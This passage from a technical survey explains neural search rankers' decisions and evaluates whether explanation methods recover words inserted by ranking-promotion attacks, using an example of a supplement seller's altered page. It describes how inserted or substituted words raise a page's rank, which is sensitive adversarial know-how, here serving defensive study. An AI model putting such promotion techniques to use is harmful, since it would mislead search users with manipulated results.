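| Without the added "symptoms" | 5.0 | 0 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Without the added "deficiency" | 3.0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

The top-k binary rule treats losing "symptoms" and losing "deficiency" as equally serious, although one lowers the score by 1 point and the other by 3. It would do even worse with $k$ set to 100, because the clean page, at rank 80, would also count as relevant. The score-based rule keeps the differences, but its formula simplifies to the copy's score divided by the top score, which makes sense only if scores are positive. Cross-encoders often give poor matches negative scores, which can make the "probability" negative.

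The two coarser rules do have the advantage of depending only on the order of the results, so an outside auditor who can submit altered documents to a search engine but can't see its scores could still use them.

Singh and Anand demonstrated EXS on DRMM with a few news articles but didn't measure whether the explanations were correct. The original test of LIRME did measure correctness, but Saha and colleagues criticize its ground truth in their survey. That ground truth came from the weights a simple statistical model gave to words in relevant documents, which can't show which words a neural ranker used. A better test uses rankers built so that the true importance of each feature can be read off directly. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models* reports that new variants of LIME were more faithful than LIRME and EXS on such rankers. Those rankers used numerical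 features of documents, so the result may not carry over to words.

### Settings that change the explanation

The methods differ greatly in cost. For the 100-token supplement page, the approximate figures are:

| Method | Access | Runs of the ranker | Same result each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, or gradient times input | White-box | 1, plus a backward pass | Yes |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | White-box | 50, each with a backward pass | Yes, with a fixed baseline |
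| Single deletion | Scores | 101 | Yes |
| Shapley value, 200 random orders | Scores | About 20,000 | No |
| LIRME | Scores | One per altered copy | No |
| EXS | Scores or ranks | 2,000 in the original system | No |

The number of copies is easy to set too low. A linear model with one weight for each of 100 tokens, plus a constant, has 101 unknowns, and 100 copies can't determine them without a regularization penalty. Singh and Anand used 2,000 copies and Fernando and colleagues used 5,000, but Agarwal's demonstration of EXS used 100, on a passage of 41 words.

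The tester also has to choose between deleting words and masking them. Deletion shortens the text and joins words that used to be apart. If the document is longer than the ranker's limit, deletion also brings text that had been cut off into the input. Masking keeps every other word in place but adds a symbol that the ranker may never have processed in a document. For an attack that inserts words, deletion seems the better choice because removing all the inserted words restores the clean page. Neither option restores the original word after a substitution.

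Some samplers change the text far more than this. Agarwal describes one that draws terms from the search index and repeats each as often as it occurs in the document. The index stores reduced forms of words and the sampler ignores their order, so a cross-encoder receives a list of terms instead of sentences. An explanation fitted to such copies may poorly reflect how the ranker handles the original document.

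Splitting words into pieces also complicates token-level explanations. In Agarwal's main example, a passage about everyday life in Thailand contains the word "sanuk", which means having fun. The ranker's tokenizer splits it into "san" and "##uk". Deleting only one piece would leave a meaningless fragment, so a perturbation method should remove whole words. With integrated gradients, the tester can add up the attributions of the pieces.

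For finding inserted tokens, it matters even more whether the explainer distinguishes between occurrences of the same word. LIRME and EXS fit one weight for each distinct word in the document, so the weight for "iron" can't show which of its four occurrences on the supplement page the seller added. Agarwal's version of occlusion has the same limitation, since it masks every occurrence of a word at once and divides the change in score by the number of occurrences. A tester needs one feature per position to measure recovery by position, because a feature that covers every occurrence of a word can only identify the word.

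Finally, the tester must decide whether to change the query as well as the document. LIRME and EXS leave the query unchanged, as did Fernando and colleagues. In *Alignment Rationale for Query-Document Relevance*, Kim, Rahimi and Allan (2022) altered both to find which part of a document answers which part of a query, and they show how changing the query can go wrong. Removing "SIGIR 2022" from "Where is SIGIR 2022" leaves "Where is", and their BERT ranker then favored documents about how people use that expression.

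Replacing the removed words with something comparable, such as the name of another conference, worked better. One test compared how necessary matching words and random words were to the ranker's decision. The results for the two were the same in 87% of cases with deletion, but in only 32% with substitution. Explaining a promoted page doesn't require changing the query, because the attacker changed only the document. Holding the query fixed also keeps the question the same. If the ranker processes all the candidates together, the tester should hold the other documents fixed too.

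With so many settings, explainers unsurprisingly disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For search, Agarwal took the top ten words from EXS for each of 50 query-document pairs and ranked the same words by occlusion. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged only 0.16. This may overstate the disagreement, since two methods could pick out the same ten words and still order them differently. But Agarwal also found serious disagreements. In the passage about Thailand, LIRME ranked "sanuk" as the most important word, while EXS and occlusion both indicated that it lowered the score.

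The top ten words in the EXS explanation of that passage included "contents" and "8139255", neither of which is in the passage. The second is the passage's ID number, so the explainer's input had probably picked up labels from the search index. This is a concern for recovery tests, because stray text like this could look just like an attacker's insertion, and checking the exact input is easy to forget.

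### Explanations that change after small edits

The Python library *ir_explain* (Saha, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes both LIRME and EXS. It has several ways of making altered copies and a measure of how much the explanation changes between them. Its pointwise module does not include integrated gradients, but Captum, a general library, provides it for models written in PyTorch.

The researchers used ir_explain to see whether EXS gives similar explanations for similar documents. They made three small edits to the passage about Thailand, changing "represent" to "represents", "several" to "multiple" and "Thai people" to "most Thai people". Only three of the ten words shown for the original passage were also shown for the edited one, even counting "represent" and "represents" as the same word. The word "important" went from raising the score to lowering it.

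Many attacks make edits of about this size. If three harmless changes can replace most of an explanation, a tester can't assume that the attack caused a difference between the explanations of the clean and attacked pages.

In their survey, Saha and colleagues describe explanations from LIRME and EXS as "often unstable", but the evidence is thin. They cite only the ir_explain study, whose published test covers one passage and only EXS. The study describes this analysis as anecdotal. The test shows that EXS explanations can change a great deal after a minor edit, but not how often this happens or whether it happens with LIRME.

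Agarwal's thesis describes what seems to be the same test, using the same passage and edits, with slightly different results. In the thesis, "life" raises the score most in both versions, but it isn't among the three shared words in the ir_explain paper. The settings may have differed, but EXS also samples its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same passage can give different explanations. Some of the apparent effect of the edits could therefore be sampling noise.

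Repeated runs can separate the effect of an edit from noise in the explainer. The tester explains the unedited page perhaps ten times with different random seeds, does the same for the edited page, and counts how many of the top ten words each pair of runs shares, both within each version and across the two. If runs on the same version share nine words on average and runs across versions share four, the edit has changed the explanation. If both averages are four, the explainer is too noisy to show whether the edit had an effect, and the tester should increase the number of copies until runs on the same version agree.

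The tester should also record both pages' scores. An edit that changes the score substantially should also change the explanation. Only an explanation that changes a lot while the ranker's behavior changes little suggests a fault in the explainer. Even a steady score isn't conclusive, because two effects of an edit might cancel out. Deleting the changed words from both versions and rescoring them would help to show whether that has happened.

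Single deletion and integrated gradients give the same answer every time, so rerunning them provides no new information. The equivalent check is to vary a setting that should be harmless, such as switching from padding tokens to mask tokens in the baseline. An inserted word that stays near the top under several reasonable baselines is much better evidence than one that appears there under only one.

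## Explaining a document's position: pairwise, listwise and counterfactual methods

A pointwise explanation shows which tokens contributed to a page's score, but the page's rank also depends on the other pages' scores. Suppose every page retrieved for "symptoms of iron deficiency" contains the word "iron", and the word adds 1.5 points to each page's score. A pointwise explainer would mark "iron" as important on all of them. Yet if the ranker ignored the word, every score would fall by 1.5 points and the order would stay the same.

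In *RankingSHAP*, Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) constructed a case like this with an artificial ranker that cuts a job candidate's score to a tenth if the candidate doesn't meet the minimum requirements. On a list where every candidate met them, this feature strongly affected each score but had no effect on the order. A pointwise Shapley explainer failed to show that the feature was irrelevant to the order.

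The result of removing a word therefore depends on which pages the tester removes it from. Deleting "iron" from the supplement page alone would lower that page's score by 1.5 points and perhaps drop it several places, while deleting it from every page would leave the order unchanged. The seller edited only one page, so explaining the promotion means removing words from that page alone. The main listwise explainers, which explain the order of a whole list, change words across all the documents.

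### From points to places

With a cross-encoder, the tester can turn a change in score into a change in rank by comparing the page's new score with the competitors' scores, which stay fixed. Suppose the tenth page scores 5.2, the eleventh scores 4.9, and 46 competitors score above 3.0. Undoing the seller's edits would then have these effects:

| Edit undone | Score | Rank | Places lost |
|---|---|---|---|
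| None | 6.0 | 9 | 0 |
| "iron" | 5.5 | 9 | 0 |
| "symptoms" | 5.0 | 10 | 1 |
| "deficiency" | 3.0 | 47 | 38 |
| All five | 2.0 | 80 | 71 |

Undoing "deficiency" lowers the page's score three times as much as undoing "symptoms", but moves the page down 38 times as many places, because many competitors score between 3.0 and 5.0. If the tenth page had scored 5.6 instead of 5.2, undoing "iron" would also have moved the page down a place, even though the ranker would have treated the word the same way.

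A pairwise explanation gives the reasons one page ranks above another. Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan note in *Rank-LIME* (2022) that EXS can produce both pairwise and pointwise explanations. For the supplement page $d'$ and a competitor $c$, the quantity to explain is the margin $f(q,d') - f(q,c)$. Deleting a word from the supplement page doesn't affect the competitor's score, so the margin falls by as much as the page's own score. Single deletion therefore gives the page's tokens the same attributions as in the pointwise case.

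The choice of competitor determines which deletions reverse the order. Undoing either "symptoms" or "deficiency" would drop the supplement page below the tenth page, which scores 5.2. No single edit would drop it below a page that scores 2.5, even though that page outranked it before the attack.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

To explain a whole list, a Shapley or LIME method has to compare the original order with the order after some words are missing. Kendall's tau does this by counting pairs of documents. If two rankings of the same $n$ documents agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then, leaving ties aside,

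$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Reversed rankings give −1, and a tau of 0.5 means that the rankings agree on 75% of pairs.

Tau is not very sensitive to a single promotion. If the supplement page is one of 100 candidates, its climb from 80th to 9th reverses its order with 71 competitors. But there are 4,950 pairs, so tau between the rankings before and after the attack is still 0.97. An explanation of the whole order could therefore be quite accurate while giving almost no weight to the words that promoted the page.

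Normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, gives more weight to the top of the list. Let $rel_j$ be the relevance of the document in position $j$. In a simple version,

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{rel_j}{\log_2(j+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG} = \frac{\text{DCG}}{\text{DCG of the best possible order}}$$

The divisor grows with $j$, so a relevant document counts for less the further down it appears. For documents A, B and C with relevance 3, 2 and 1, swapping the top two lowers nDCG more than swapping the bottom two, while tau is the same for both:

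| Order | Kendall's tau with A, B, C | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| B, A, C | 0.33 | 0.92 |

### Rank-LIME

Rank-LIME keeps LIME's linear model but fits it to rankings instead of scores. It makes altered versions $z$ of the query and its documents, then looks for a linear model $g$ that orders the documents as the ranker $f$ does. The objective is

$$\min_g \; \sum_z \pi(z)\,\ell\big(f(z), g(z)\big) + \Omega(g)$$

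Here $\ell$ measures how far apart the two orders are, $\pi(z)$ is LIME's closeness weight, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complicated explanations.

Tau and nDCG don't work directly as $\ell$ because they stay constant as the weights change, then jump when two documents swap places. Chowdhury and her co-authors tried four smooth substitutes, and the best was ApproxNDCG, an approximation of nDCG. To make the altered texts more realistic, they also changed the frequencies of related words together, using correlations from 1,000 training documents.

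Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method on 50 MS MARCO queries, explaining the top ten documents for each with eight words. To measure fidelity, they ranked the documents by the summed weights of their words and compared this order with the ranker's. The average Kendall's tau was 0.47 for a BERT ranker and 0.48 for a T5 ranker, which means that about 74% of document pairs were in the same order as in the ranker's list. The best competing method, which combined EXS's pairwise explanations, reached 0.42 and 0.41. In early experiments, they also found that words from pointwise explanations could not reliably reproduce the ranker's order.

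### RankingSHAP and RankSHAP

Both of these methods put a measure of a ranking into the Shapley formula where a pointwise explainer would put a document's score. They differ in the measure. Let $\pi_q$ be the original ranking, and let $R(S)$ be the ranking the model produces when only the features in $S$ are present. RankingSHAP's default measure is

$$v(S) = \tau(\pi_q, R(S))$$

A feature's attribution is then its average contribution to keeping the original order. To mask a feature, the method replaces its value with values from a sample of other data, using the same values for every document. In the artificial job ranker, masking the minimum requirements this way changed all the qualified candidates' scores by the same factor, so RankingSHAP correctly gave the feature an attribution of about zero.

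RankingSHAP was also the only one of three explainers to give a candidate's university more weight when the candidates came from universities with different grading systems. In that case, the artificial ranker has to use the university to interpret the grades. Heuss and colleagues ran their other tests on rankers that use numerical features, so they didn't test whether the method works on the words of a document.

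Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, did test text rankers. Their measure is

$$v(S) = \text{nDCG}(R(S))$$

RankSHAP needs a relevance value for every document. Human labels are often unavailable, so the ranker's own scores can be used instead. The original order is then the best possible one by definition, and RankSHAP shows which words help to preserve it, especially near the top. The promoted supplement page counts as relevant in this case only because the ranker gave it a high score. With human labels, its promotion could lower nDCG, so the words that caused the promotion could get negative attributions.

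The tests covered 250 queries from MS MARCO and 250 from Robust04, a collection of news articles. For a BERT ranker on MS MARCO, fidelity compared as follows, with each explanation limited to seven words:

| Documents explained | EXS | Rank-LIME | RankingSHAP | RankSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Top 20 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Top 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

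Across all the rankers and datasets, Chowdhury and colleagues report an average relative gain for RankSHAP of 25.78% over the best competing method, or 19.68% when larger displacements count for more. In the top ten for BERT, RankSHAP's explanations order about 80% of pairs correctly, compared with 73% for RankingSHAP.

The fidelity test does not fit the two Shapley methods very well, because it assumes that a word with a high attribution raises the documents that contain it. Suppose "recipe" appears only on cooking pages and lowers their scores. Removing it everywhere would raise those pages and disturb the original order, so "recipe" could get a positive attribution without having raised any page. The fidelity test would then add points to those pages. A positive listwise attribution therefore does not by itself show that a word promoted any document.

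In a user study, 30 people saw sets of five short passages with bar charts of word attributions, and tried to reproduce the ranker's order and guess the query. For the ordering task, the average tau was 0.56 with RankSHAP, 0.52 with RankingSHAP, 0.47 with Rank-LIME and 0.23 with random attributions. RankSHAP therefore beat RankingSHAP by about 8%. The paper claims a 19.1% advantage over the strongest competitor, but that figure matches the gap to Rank-LIME. For guessing the query, it claims a lead of at least 30.9%, but the published averages of 0.69 and 0.58 give a lead of 19%. The attributions helped people more than random ones did, but the evidence that RankSHAP helps more than RankingSHAP is weaker than the paper suggests.

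### What the axioms settle

Chowdhury, Zick and Allan's main argument for RankSHAP is that it satisfies four axioms, which adapt the standard Shapley ones to rankings:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the difference in effectiveness between the ranking with all features and the ranking with none.
- Missingness: a feature that never changes the effectiveness of the ranking gets zero.
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally in every combination get equal attributions.
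- Monotonicity: if a feature contributes at least as much in one ranker as in another in every combination, its attribution in the first is at least as high.

"Effectiveness" here means a measure of ranking quality, such as nDCG, which can't fall when a more relevant document swaps places with a less relevant one above it. EXS, Rank-LIME and RankingSHAP each violate all four axioms, according to *RankSHAP*.

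Heuss and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that their method, RankingSHAP, inherits SHAP's axioms because it applies ordinary SHAP to a single number, the tau between two rankings. This seems right on their definition. Exact Shapley values of tau add up to the total change in tau, and the same holds for nDCG.

The critics also analyze a formula that differs from the original. They describe RankingSHAP as fitting a simple model by comparing that model's ranking with the black-box ranker's, using a squared tau. The original definition calculates tau between the ranker's own outputs before and after masking. RankingSHAP does fail to divide up a change in nDCG, but Heuss and colleagues never intended it to. They say there is no universal measure for ranking decisions, and they let the user choose one to suit the question, which might concern the order of the top results or the position of one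 document.

The axioms therefore can't show whether tau or nDCG is better to explain. They also apply to exact Shapley values, but both methods estimate these values from samples.

### MULTIPLEX

*Listwise Explanations for Ranking Models Using Multiple Explainers* (Lyu and Anand, 2023) presents MULTIPLEX, a method that tries to reproduce a neural ranking with three simple rankers and an expanded query. One ranker counts matching words, another gives more weight to matches in early paragraphs, and the third compares word meanings using fixed word vectors. The explanation is the set of terms added to the query, up to ten in the experiments.

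The method starts with 200 candidate terms from the ranked documents and a sample of 500 document pairs. For a simple ranker $\Psi$, a term $t$ and a pair in which the neural ranker put $d_i$ above $d_j$, it computes

$$\Psi(t,d_i) - \Psi(t,d_j)$$

A positive value means that the term supports the neural ranker's choice. In an invented example, "fatigue" scores +0.2 on one pair and −0.1 on another, while "anaemia" scores −0.1 and +0.3. Each term alone contradicts the ranker on one pair, but their combined scores are +0.1 and +0.2, so together they support its choice on both. MULTIPLEX searches for a small set of terms that covers as many pairs as possible across the three simple rankers.

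For the query "keyboard review", a BERT ranker placed a page about musical keyboards above one about computer keyboards, while DPR, another neural ranker, placed them in the opposite order. MULTIPLEX returned different terms for the two orderings, so it can also explain how a ranker orders a single pair of documents.

On the reported fidelity measure, the explanations covered 85% to 88% of all pairs in lists of 100 documents for three neural rankers. A pair counts as covered if any one of the simple rankers gets it right, so 88% coverage doesn't mean that the method explained 88% of the neural ranker's choices. Three simple rankers that ordered each pair at random, independently of one another, would cover 87.5% of pairs. The simple rankers used in the method are not independent, so their chance level is probably lower. Saha and colleagues also note that the result holds only within a "restricted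 setup".

The added terms account for only a small part of the coverage. With just the original query, the same three simple rankers covered 80% to 82%, so the terms raised coverage by five to seven percentage points. Lyu and Anand caution that fidelity may not reflect a complex model's real logic.

Lyu and Anand did find one connection between the explanations and attacks. When they added explanation terms to low-ranked documents, the documents rose, and MULTIPLEX's terms raised them more than the other methods' terms did. "Wikipedia" was an explanation term for many queries, which did not surprise them, since human labellers usually mark Wikipedia pages as relevant and the rankers may have learned that association. It was also among the tokens that promoted documents across queries in *BERT Rankers are Brittle*.

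### Whether the explanation points into one document

A tester can compare an explanation with inserted tokens only if the explanation refers to tokens in the attacked page. As published, none of the four listwise methods produces such an explanation.

| Method | What it returns | What it changes to get there | Located in one document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-LIME | A weight for each word | Word frequencies in the query and documents | No |
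| RankingSHAP | An attribution for each feature | The same features in every document | No |
| RankSHAP | An attribution for each word stem | Every occurrence in the query and documents | No |
| MULTIPLEX | Up to ten terms for the whole list | The query given to the simple rankers | No; the page may not contain the term |

For the supplement page, RankSHAP would measure the importance of "iron" by deleting it from the query and from every page, which changes both the search and the seller's text. It would therefore not measure the effect of the added "iron" separately. If "iron" scored highest, this would not count as recovering the added word, because "iron" could easily score highest for a list with no attacked page.

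The exception is an inserted word that appears nowhere else in the query or the candidate documents. Deleting "tornadoes" everywhere is then the same as deleting it from the attacked page. Even so, the explanation might give the word a low value, because moving one page changes the tau of a long list very little.

A tester could adapt some of these methods. Heuss and colleagues reimplemented Rank-LIME for numerical features so that it computed attributions for each document, then averaged them or took the highest. Keeping the separate values would at least show which document a feature belonged to. They also suggest an objective for RankingSHAP that measures how far one document moves from its original rank. Combining this objective with masking tokens only in the attacked page, one position at a time, would give a Shapley explanation of that page's rank that could sensibly be compared with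 the inserted tokens.

That version would need only the order of the results, so it could also work with language models that rank all the candidates together without giving scores. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) describes these models as highly sensitive to the order in which they receive the documents. The tester should therefore keep the input order fixed or average over several orders. Otherwise, a page might move because of its position in the prompt, and the explanation would wrongly attribute the move to a missing word.

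### Removing text until a page drops

Counterfactual explanations look for a minimal change to the input that would change the output in a stated way, rather than dividing credit among parts of the input. *CREDENCE* (Rorseth, Kargar and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to rankings by looking for the fewest sentences whose removal pushes a document below rank $k$. It removes whole sentences to keep the remaining text grammatical.

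The search removes single sentences first, then pairs, and so on. Among sets of the same size, it starts with those whose sentences contain the most query words. After each removal it reruns the ranker and keeps the set if the document has dropped below rank $k$. Because it checks every smaller set first, the first set it keeps is guaranteed to contain as few sentences as possible.

In the main example, the monoT5 ranker placed a conspiracy article about vaccines and microchips third for the query "covid outbreak". Removing the only two sentences that mentioned both "covid" and "outbreak" dropped it to 11th. The explanation consists of sentences from a particular document, so a tester can check them for inserted tokens.

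Of the methods here, this one comes closest to undoing a promotion. If the seller had put all five words into one new sentence, deleting that sentence would restore the clean page and drop it to 80th. But CREDENCE only requires the page to fall below rank $k$. With $k$ set to 10, deleting one of the page's original sentences might also be enough, if it lowered the score from 6.0 to 4.5. Both explanations would be one sentence long, and the method could favor the seller's sentence only for the number of query words it contains. CREDENCE can return more than one explanation, so asking for several would help.

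Sentences are also a coarse unit for locating small attacks. If an attacker inserts one word into a 20-word sentence, CREDENCE can at best return all 21 words. It can't restore the original words after a synonym attack either.

CREDENCE can also search for a similar document that ranks outside the top $k$. For the conspiracy article, it found a near copy that lacked the words "covid" and "outbreak". This kind of search might find a page's clean text, or something close to it, if that exists elsewhere in the collection.

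The remaining counterfactual methods change the query. CREDENCE found that adding "5G" to the query "covid outbreak" moved the article from third to second place, and adding "5G microchip" moved it to first. *Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023) looks for changes to the query that would make a lower-ranked document rank higher. These explanations can help someone rephrase a search, but they consist of query words, so they can't be compared with the tokens inserted in a document.

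### Adding words until a page rises

Chandna and Sen (2024), in *A Counterfactual Explanation Framework for Retrieval Models*, ask which words a low-ranked document lacks. They train a simple classifier to predict from a document's word counts whether it will reach the top results for a query. They then search for changes to the counts that would flip the prediction, favoring small changes and keeping only solutions that add words. Finally, they add the words and run the real ranker to see whether the document rises.

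For monoT5, the added words raised 82% of MS MARCO passages in the ranking. The additions were about 13 words long, and the passages averaged 65 words. Adding the query words missing from each passage raised only 52%. As with the attacks, any rise counts as a success. For the query "what is a caret?", adding "display", "diamond" and "weight" raised the document, even though a caret is a typographical mark and diamonds are weighed in carats.

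This is very close to what an attack produces. Chandna and Sen compare their method with *PRADA* and find that theirs raises slightly more documents, 82% against 80% for monoT5 and 75% against 74% for ColBERT, another neural ranker. They argue that attacks usually make minimal changes, often by substituting words, whereas their method adds words to show what a document was missing. But several attacks on neural rankers also insert words, so insertion alone can't distinguish their method from an attack.

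The counterfactual method is unsuited to a recovery test. Run on the clean supplement page, it might suggest some of the words the seller added, which would show that it had predicted the attack but not which words in the attacked page are responsible for the rank. Chandna and Sen compared their method's words with those from EXS on 50 document pairs and found an overlap of only 21.46%. Some of this gap is expected, since EXS weights words already in the document while the counterfactual search mostly suggests new ones. The overlap with MULTIPLEX was 9.57%.

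### What separates a counterfactual from an attack

The resemblance has a mathematical basis. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared methods for explaining decisions, such as a refused loan, with methods for fooling classifiers. One common way to find a counterfactual $x'$ for an input $x$ is to solve

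$$\min_{x'} \; (f(x') - s)^2 + \lambda\, d(x, x')$$

where $s$ is the score the person wants and $d$ measures how much the input changes. A well-known attack by Carlini and Wagner solves

$$\min_{x'} \; c\,\ell(x') + d(x, x')$$

where $\ell$ is small once the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. Both look for a nearby input with a different output, and $\lambda$ and $c$ set the balance between the two aims.

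For a linear score $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the solutions can be identical. With suitable settings, both methods make the change

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

For example, if $w = (3, 4)$, the current score is −5 and the target is 0, then $\delta = (0.6, 0.8)$. This change raises the score by $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, whether a loan applicant or an attacker makes it.

In experiments with data on income, bail and credit, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that methods of the same type ranked the features to change in almost the same order, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00. Methods of different types agreed less, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 for a neural network on the income data. The proofs don't apply directly to text rankers, because words can't be changed by fractional amounts. But promotion attacks and counterfactuals that raise a document both still involve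 searching for a small edit that improves its rank.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in what the changes mean. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that they also differ formally, in their relation to the true label and in how close they must stay to the original input.

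For a ranker, the document's actual relevance plays the role of the true label. If a hospital adds a missing list of symptoms to its page on iron deficiency, the page is better and the ranker is right to move it up. The ranker makes a mistake if it moves the supplement seller's page up by the same amount after the seller adds five stray words. Both edits are valid counterfactuals, but only the seller's is a promotion attack. The ranker's scores don't show which edit is the attack, so somebody has to judge the pages' relevance without relying on the ranker. This judgement can be difficult even for a person, as with the inserted sentence about prenatal vitamins.

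Staying close to the original document matters more to an attacker, who needs the edit to go unnoticed. An explanation can propose a large change as long as it is informative, and Chandna and Sen set no limit on the number of added words. Plausibility doesn't reliably distinguish attacks from counterfactual explanations either, since some attacks produce fluent sentences and a counterfactual may be just a list of words.

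An explanation and an attack differ most clearly in purpose, but purpose can't be detected from the text. A search company might tell a site owner which words would raise a page, only to explain its ranking, and the owner could paste them in without improving the page. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are tricking their own models. In this case the company would be, because its explanation and the owner's attack would consist of the same words.

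## Measuring how far an explanation recovers the inserted tokens

A tester can measure recovery in several ways when an explanation points to parts of the attacked page. Some rules score well on all of these measures without running the ranker.

### Counting matches among the top tokens

Let $I$ be the set of inserted tokens and $T_k$ the $k$ tokens with the highest attributions. Precision is the fraction of the top tokens that the attack inserted, and recall is the fraction of the inserted tokens that reach the top:

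$$P@k = \frac{|T_k \cap I|}{k}, \qquad R@k = \frac{|T_k \cap I|}{|I|}$$

If an explainer puts three of the supplement seller's five words in its top 10, its precision is 0.30 and its recall is 0.60. A random ordering of the page's 100 tokens would average a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 0.10, and would put three or more of the five words in the top 10 only about once in 150 tries.

Precision and recall both depend on $k$. With five inserted tokens and a $k$ of 10, precision can't exceed 0.50, while recall can only rise as $k$ grows. Setting $k$ to the number of inserted tokens makes the two equal. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used this setting for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* They trained the classifiers to base their answers on special tokens, inserted one or two of these into each test text, and checked whether explainers ranked them first. A moderator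 doesn't know how many tokens an attacker added, so the tester should also report results for a fixed $k$, such as 10.

Precision and recall ignore the order within the top $k$. Average precision takes it into account. If $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th inserted token that a reader meets going down the list, then

$$AP = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i=1}^{|I|} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

Here are two invented explainers with the same precision and recall at 10:

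| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of "deficiency" | 1 | 8 |
| Rank of "symptoms" | 4 | 9 |
| Rank of the added "iron" | 8 | 10 |
| Rank of "fatigue" | 30 | 30 |
| Rank of "relevant" | 60 | 60 |
| Precision at 10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average precision | 0.42 | 0.17 |

A random order would have an average precision of about 0.09 on this page, so B is only about twice as good as chance.

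Average precision depends little on where the last inserted tokens rank. If explainer A moved "relevant" from 60th to 100th place, its average precision would fall by less than 0.01. Bastings and colleagues therefore also report how far down the ranking a reader must go to find every inserted token, which is 60 places for both A and B. In one of their tests, a gradient explainer with a precision of 0.60 needed 21 places on average, while another with a precision of 0.56 needed only 13. The first tended to put one of the two inserted tokens at the top and the other far down.

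All these measures count every inserted token equally, even though "deficiency" raised the score by much more than "iron" did. To weight tokens by their effect, the tester can undo the ones the explainer found and divide the resulting drop in score by the total rise. For A and B, undoing the three words in the top 10 removes the entire promotion. An explainer with "iron", "relevant" and "fatigue" in its top 10 would have the same precision and recall, but undoing those words would lower the score only from 6.0 to 5.5, an eighth of the rise.

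### The share of positive attribution

Rankings also discard the size of the attributions. The share of positive attribution on inserted tokens keeps it:

$$M = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(a_i, 0)}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of token $i$. This measure is a version of relevance mass accuracy, which *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) introduced for images. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) also adapts relevance mass accuracy to positive attributions.

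The inserted tokens' share of positive attribution can be high because of a single token, and it also depends on page length. Suppose the inserted tokens "deficiency", "symptoms" and "iron" get scores of 3.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the inserted "relevant" and "fatigue" get zero, and each of the 95 original tokens gets 0.02. The inserted tokens then have 70% of the positive attribution. With 400 more original tokens at 0.02 each, their share would fall to 31%, although the same three words would still rank highest. The share expected by chance would fall proportionally more, from 5% to 1%. The tester should therefore report the chance level alongside the share and compare explainers on the same pages.

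Setting negative attributions to zero keeps $M$ between 0 and 1. Without that step, if the inserted tokens' attributions totalled 4.5 and the other tokens' totalled −3.5, the inserted tokens' share would be 450%. But the step hides any inserted tokens that the explainer marks as lowering the score, so the tester should count those separately. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a measure that covers both positive and negative evidence. For a promotion attack, though, a strongly negative attribution on an inserted token shouldn't count as a success.

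Explainers that return only the length of a gradient have no positive or negative signs to check, but they may still find inserted tokens well. Bastings and colleagues got their best results on BERT with an explainer of this kind.

Evaluators also have to choose how to reduce the hundreds of gradient entries for a token's embedding to one attribution. The CLEVR-XAI study compared ten methods for the similar problem of combining an image's color channels, and reported the best one for each explainer and measure. This probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. Choosing the method on one set of pages and testing it on another avoids the problem.

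### Word pieces, repeated words and long pages

If the tokenizer splits an inserted word into three pieces, a token-level count treats it as three successes or three failures. Combining the pieces first and ranking whole words is better. Adding the pieces' attributions works for integrated gradients, but adding gradient lengths would favor words with many pieces, so using the largest gradient length among a word's pieces is safer.

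Explainers such as LIRME give each distinct word a single weight, so all four occurrences of "iron" would tie. If they tied for second to fifth place, the tester should count each of those places as a quarter of a match. Software often breaks ties by order of appearance, which would raise the explainer's score whenever the attack put its tokens at the start of the page.

Bastings and colleagues inserted tokens that appeared nowhere in the original data, so an inserted token could not be confused with an original one. Promotion attacks reuse ordinary words, which may already occur in the document, so a tester checking whether an explainer finds the right occurrence should report results for repeated words separately.

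In its faithfulness tests, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets $k$ to 1% to 5% of the length for long texts and to one to five tokens for short texts. A percentage suits attacks that change more words in longer documents, such as synonym substitution. It is less suitable for measuring recovery of a one-word insertion, because a longer page would give the explainer more chances to find the same word.

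Chance levels also differ between attacks. When Karmakar and colleagues ran the *PRADA* synonym attack against BERT on the 2019 queries, it changed 12.3% of a document's tokens on average, while their own gradient-placed insertion changed 1.5%. With $k$ equal to the number of changed tokens, an average precision at $k$ of 0.30 would be about 2.4 times chance for *PRADA* and 20 times chance for the insertion. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli and colleagues report the number of inserted tokens relative to document length, so a chance level for their attacks is easy to calculate.

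### Rules that never run the ranker

Beating chance is not enough, because marking every query word except "of" also does that on the supplement page:

| Method | Tokens marked | Inserted tokens found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
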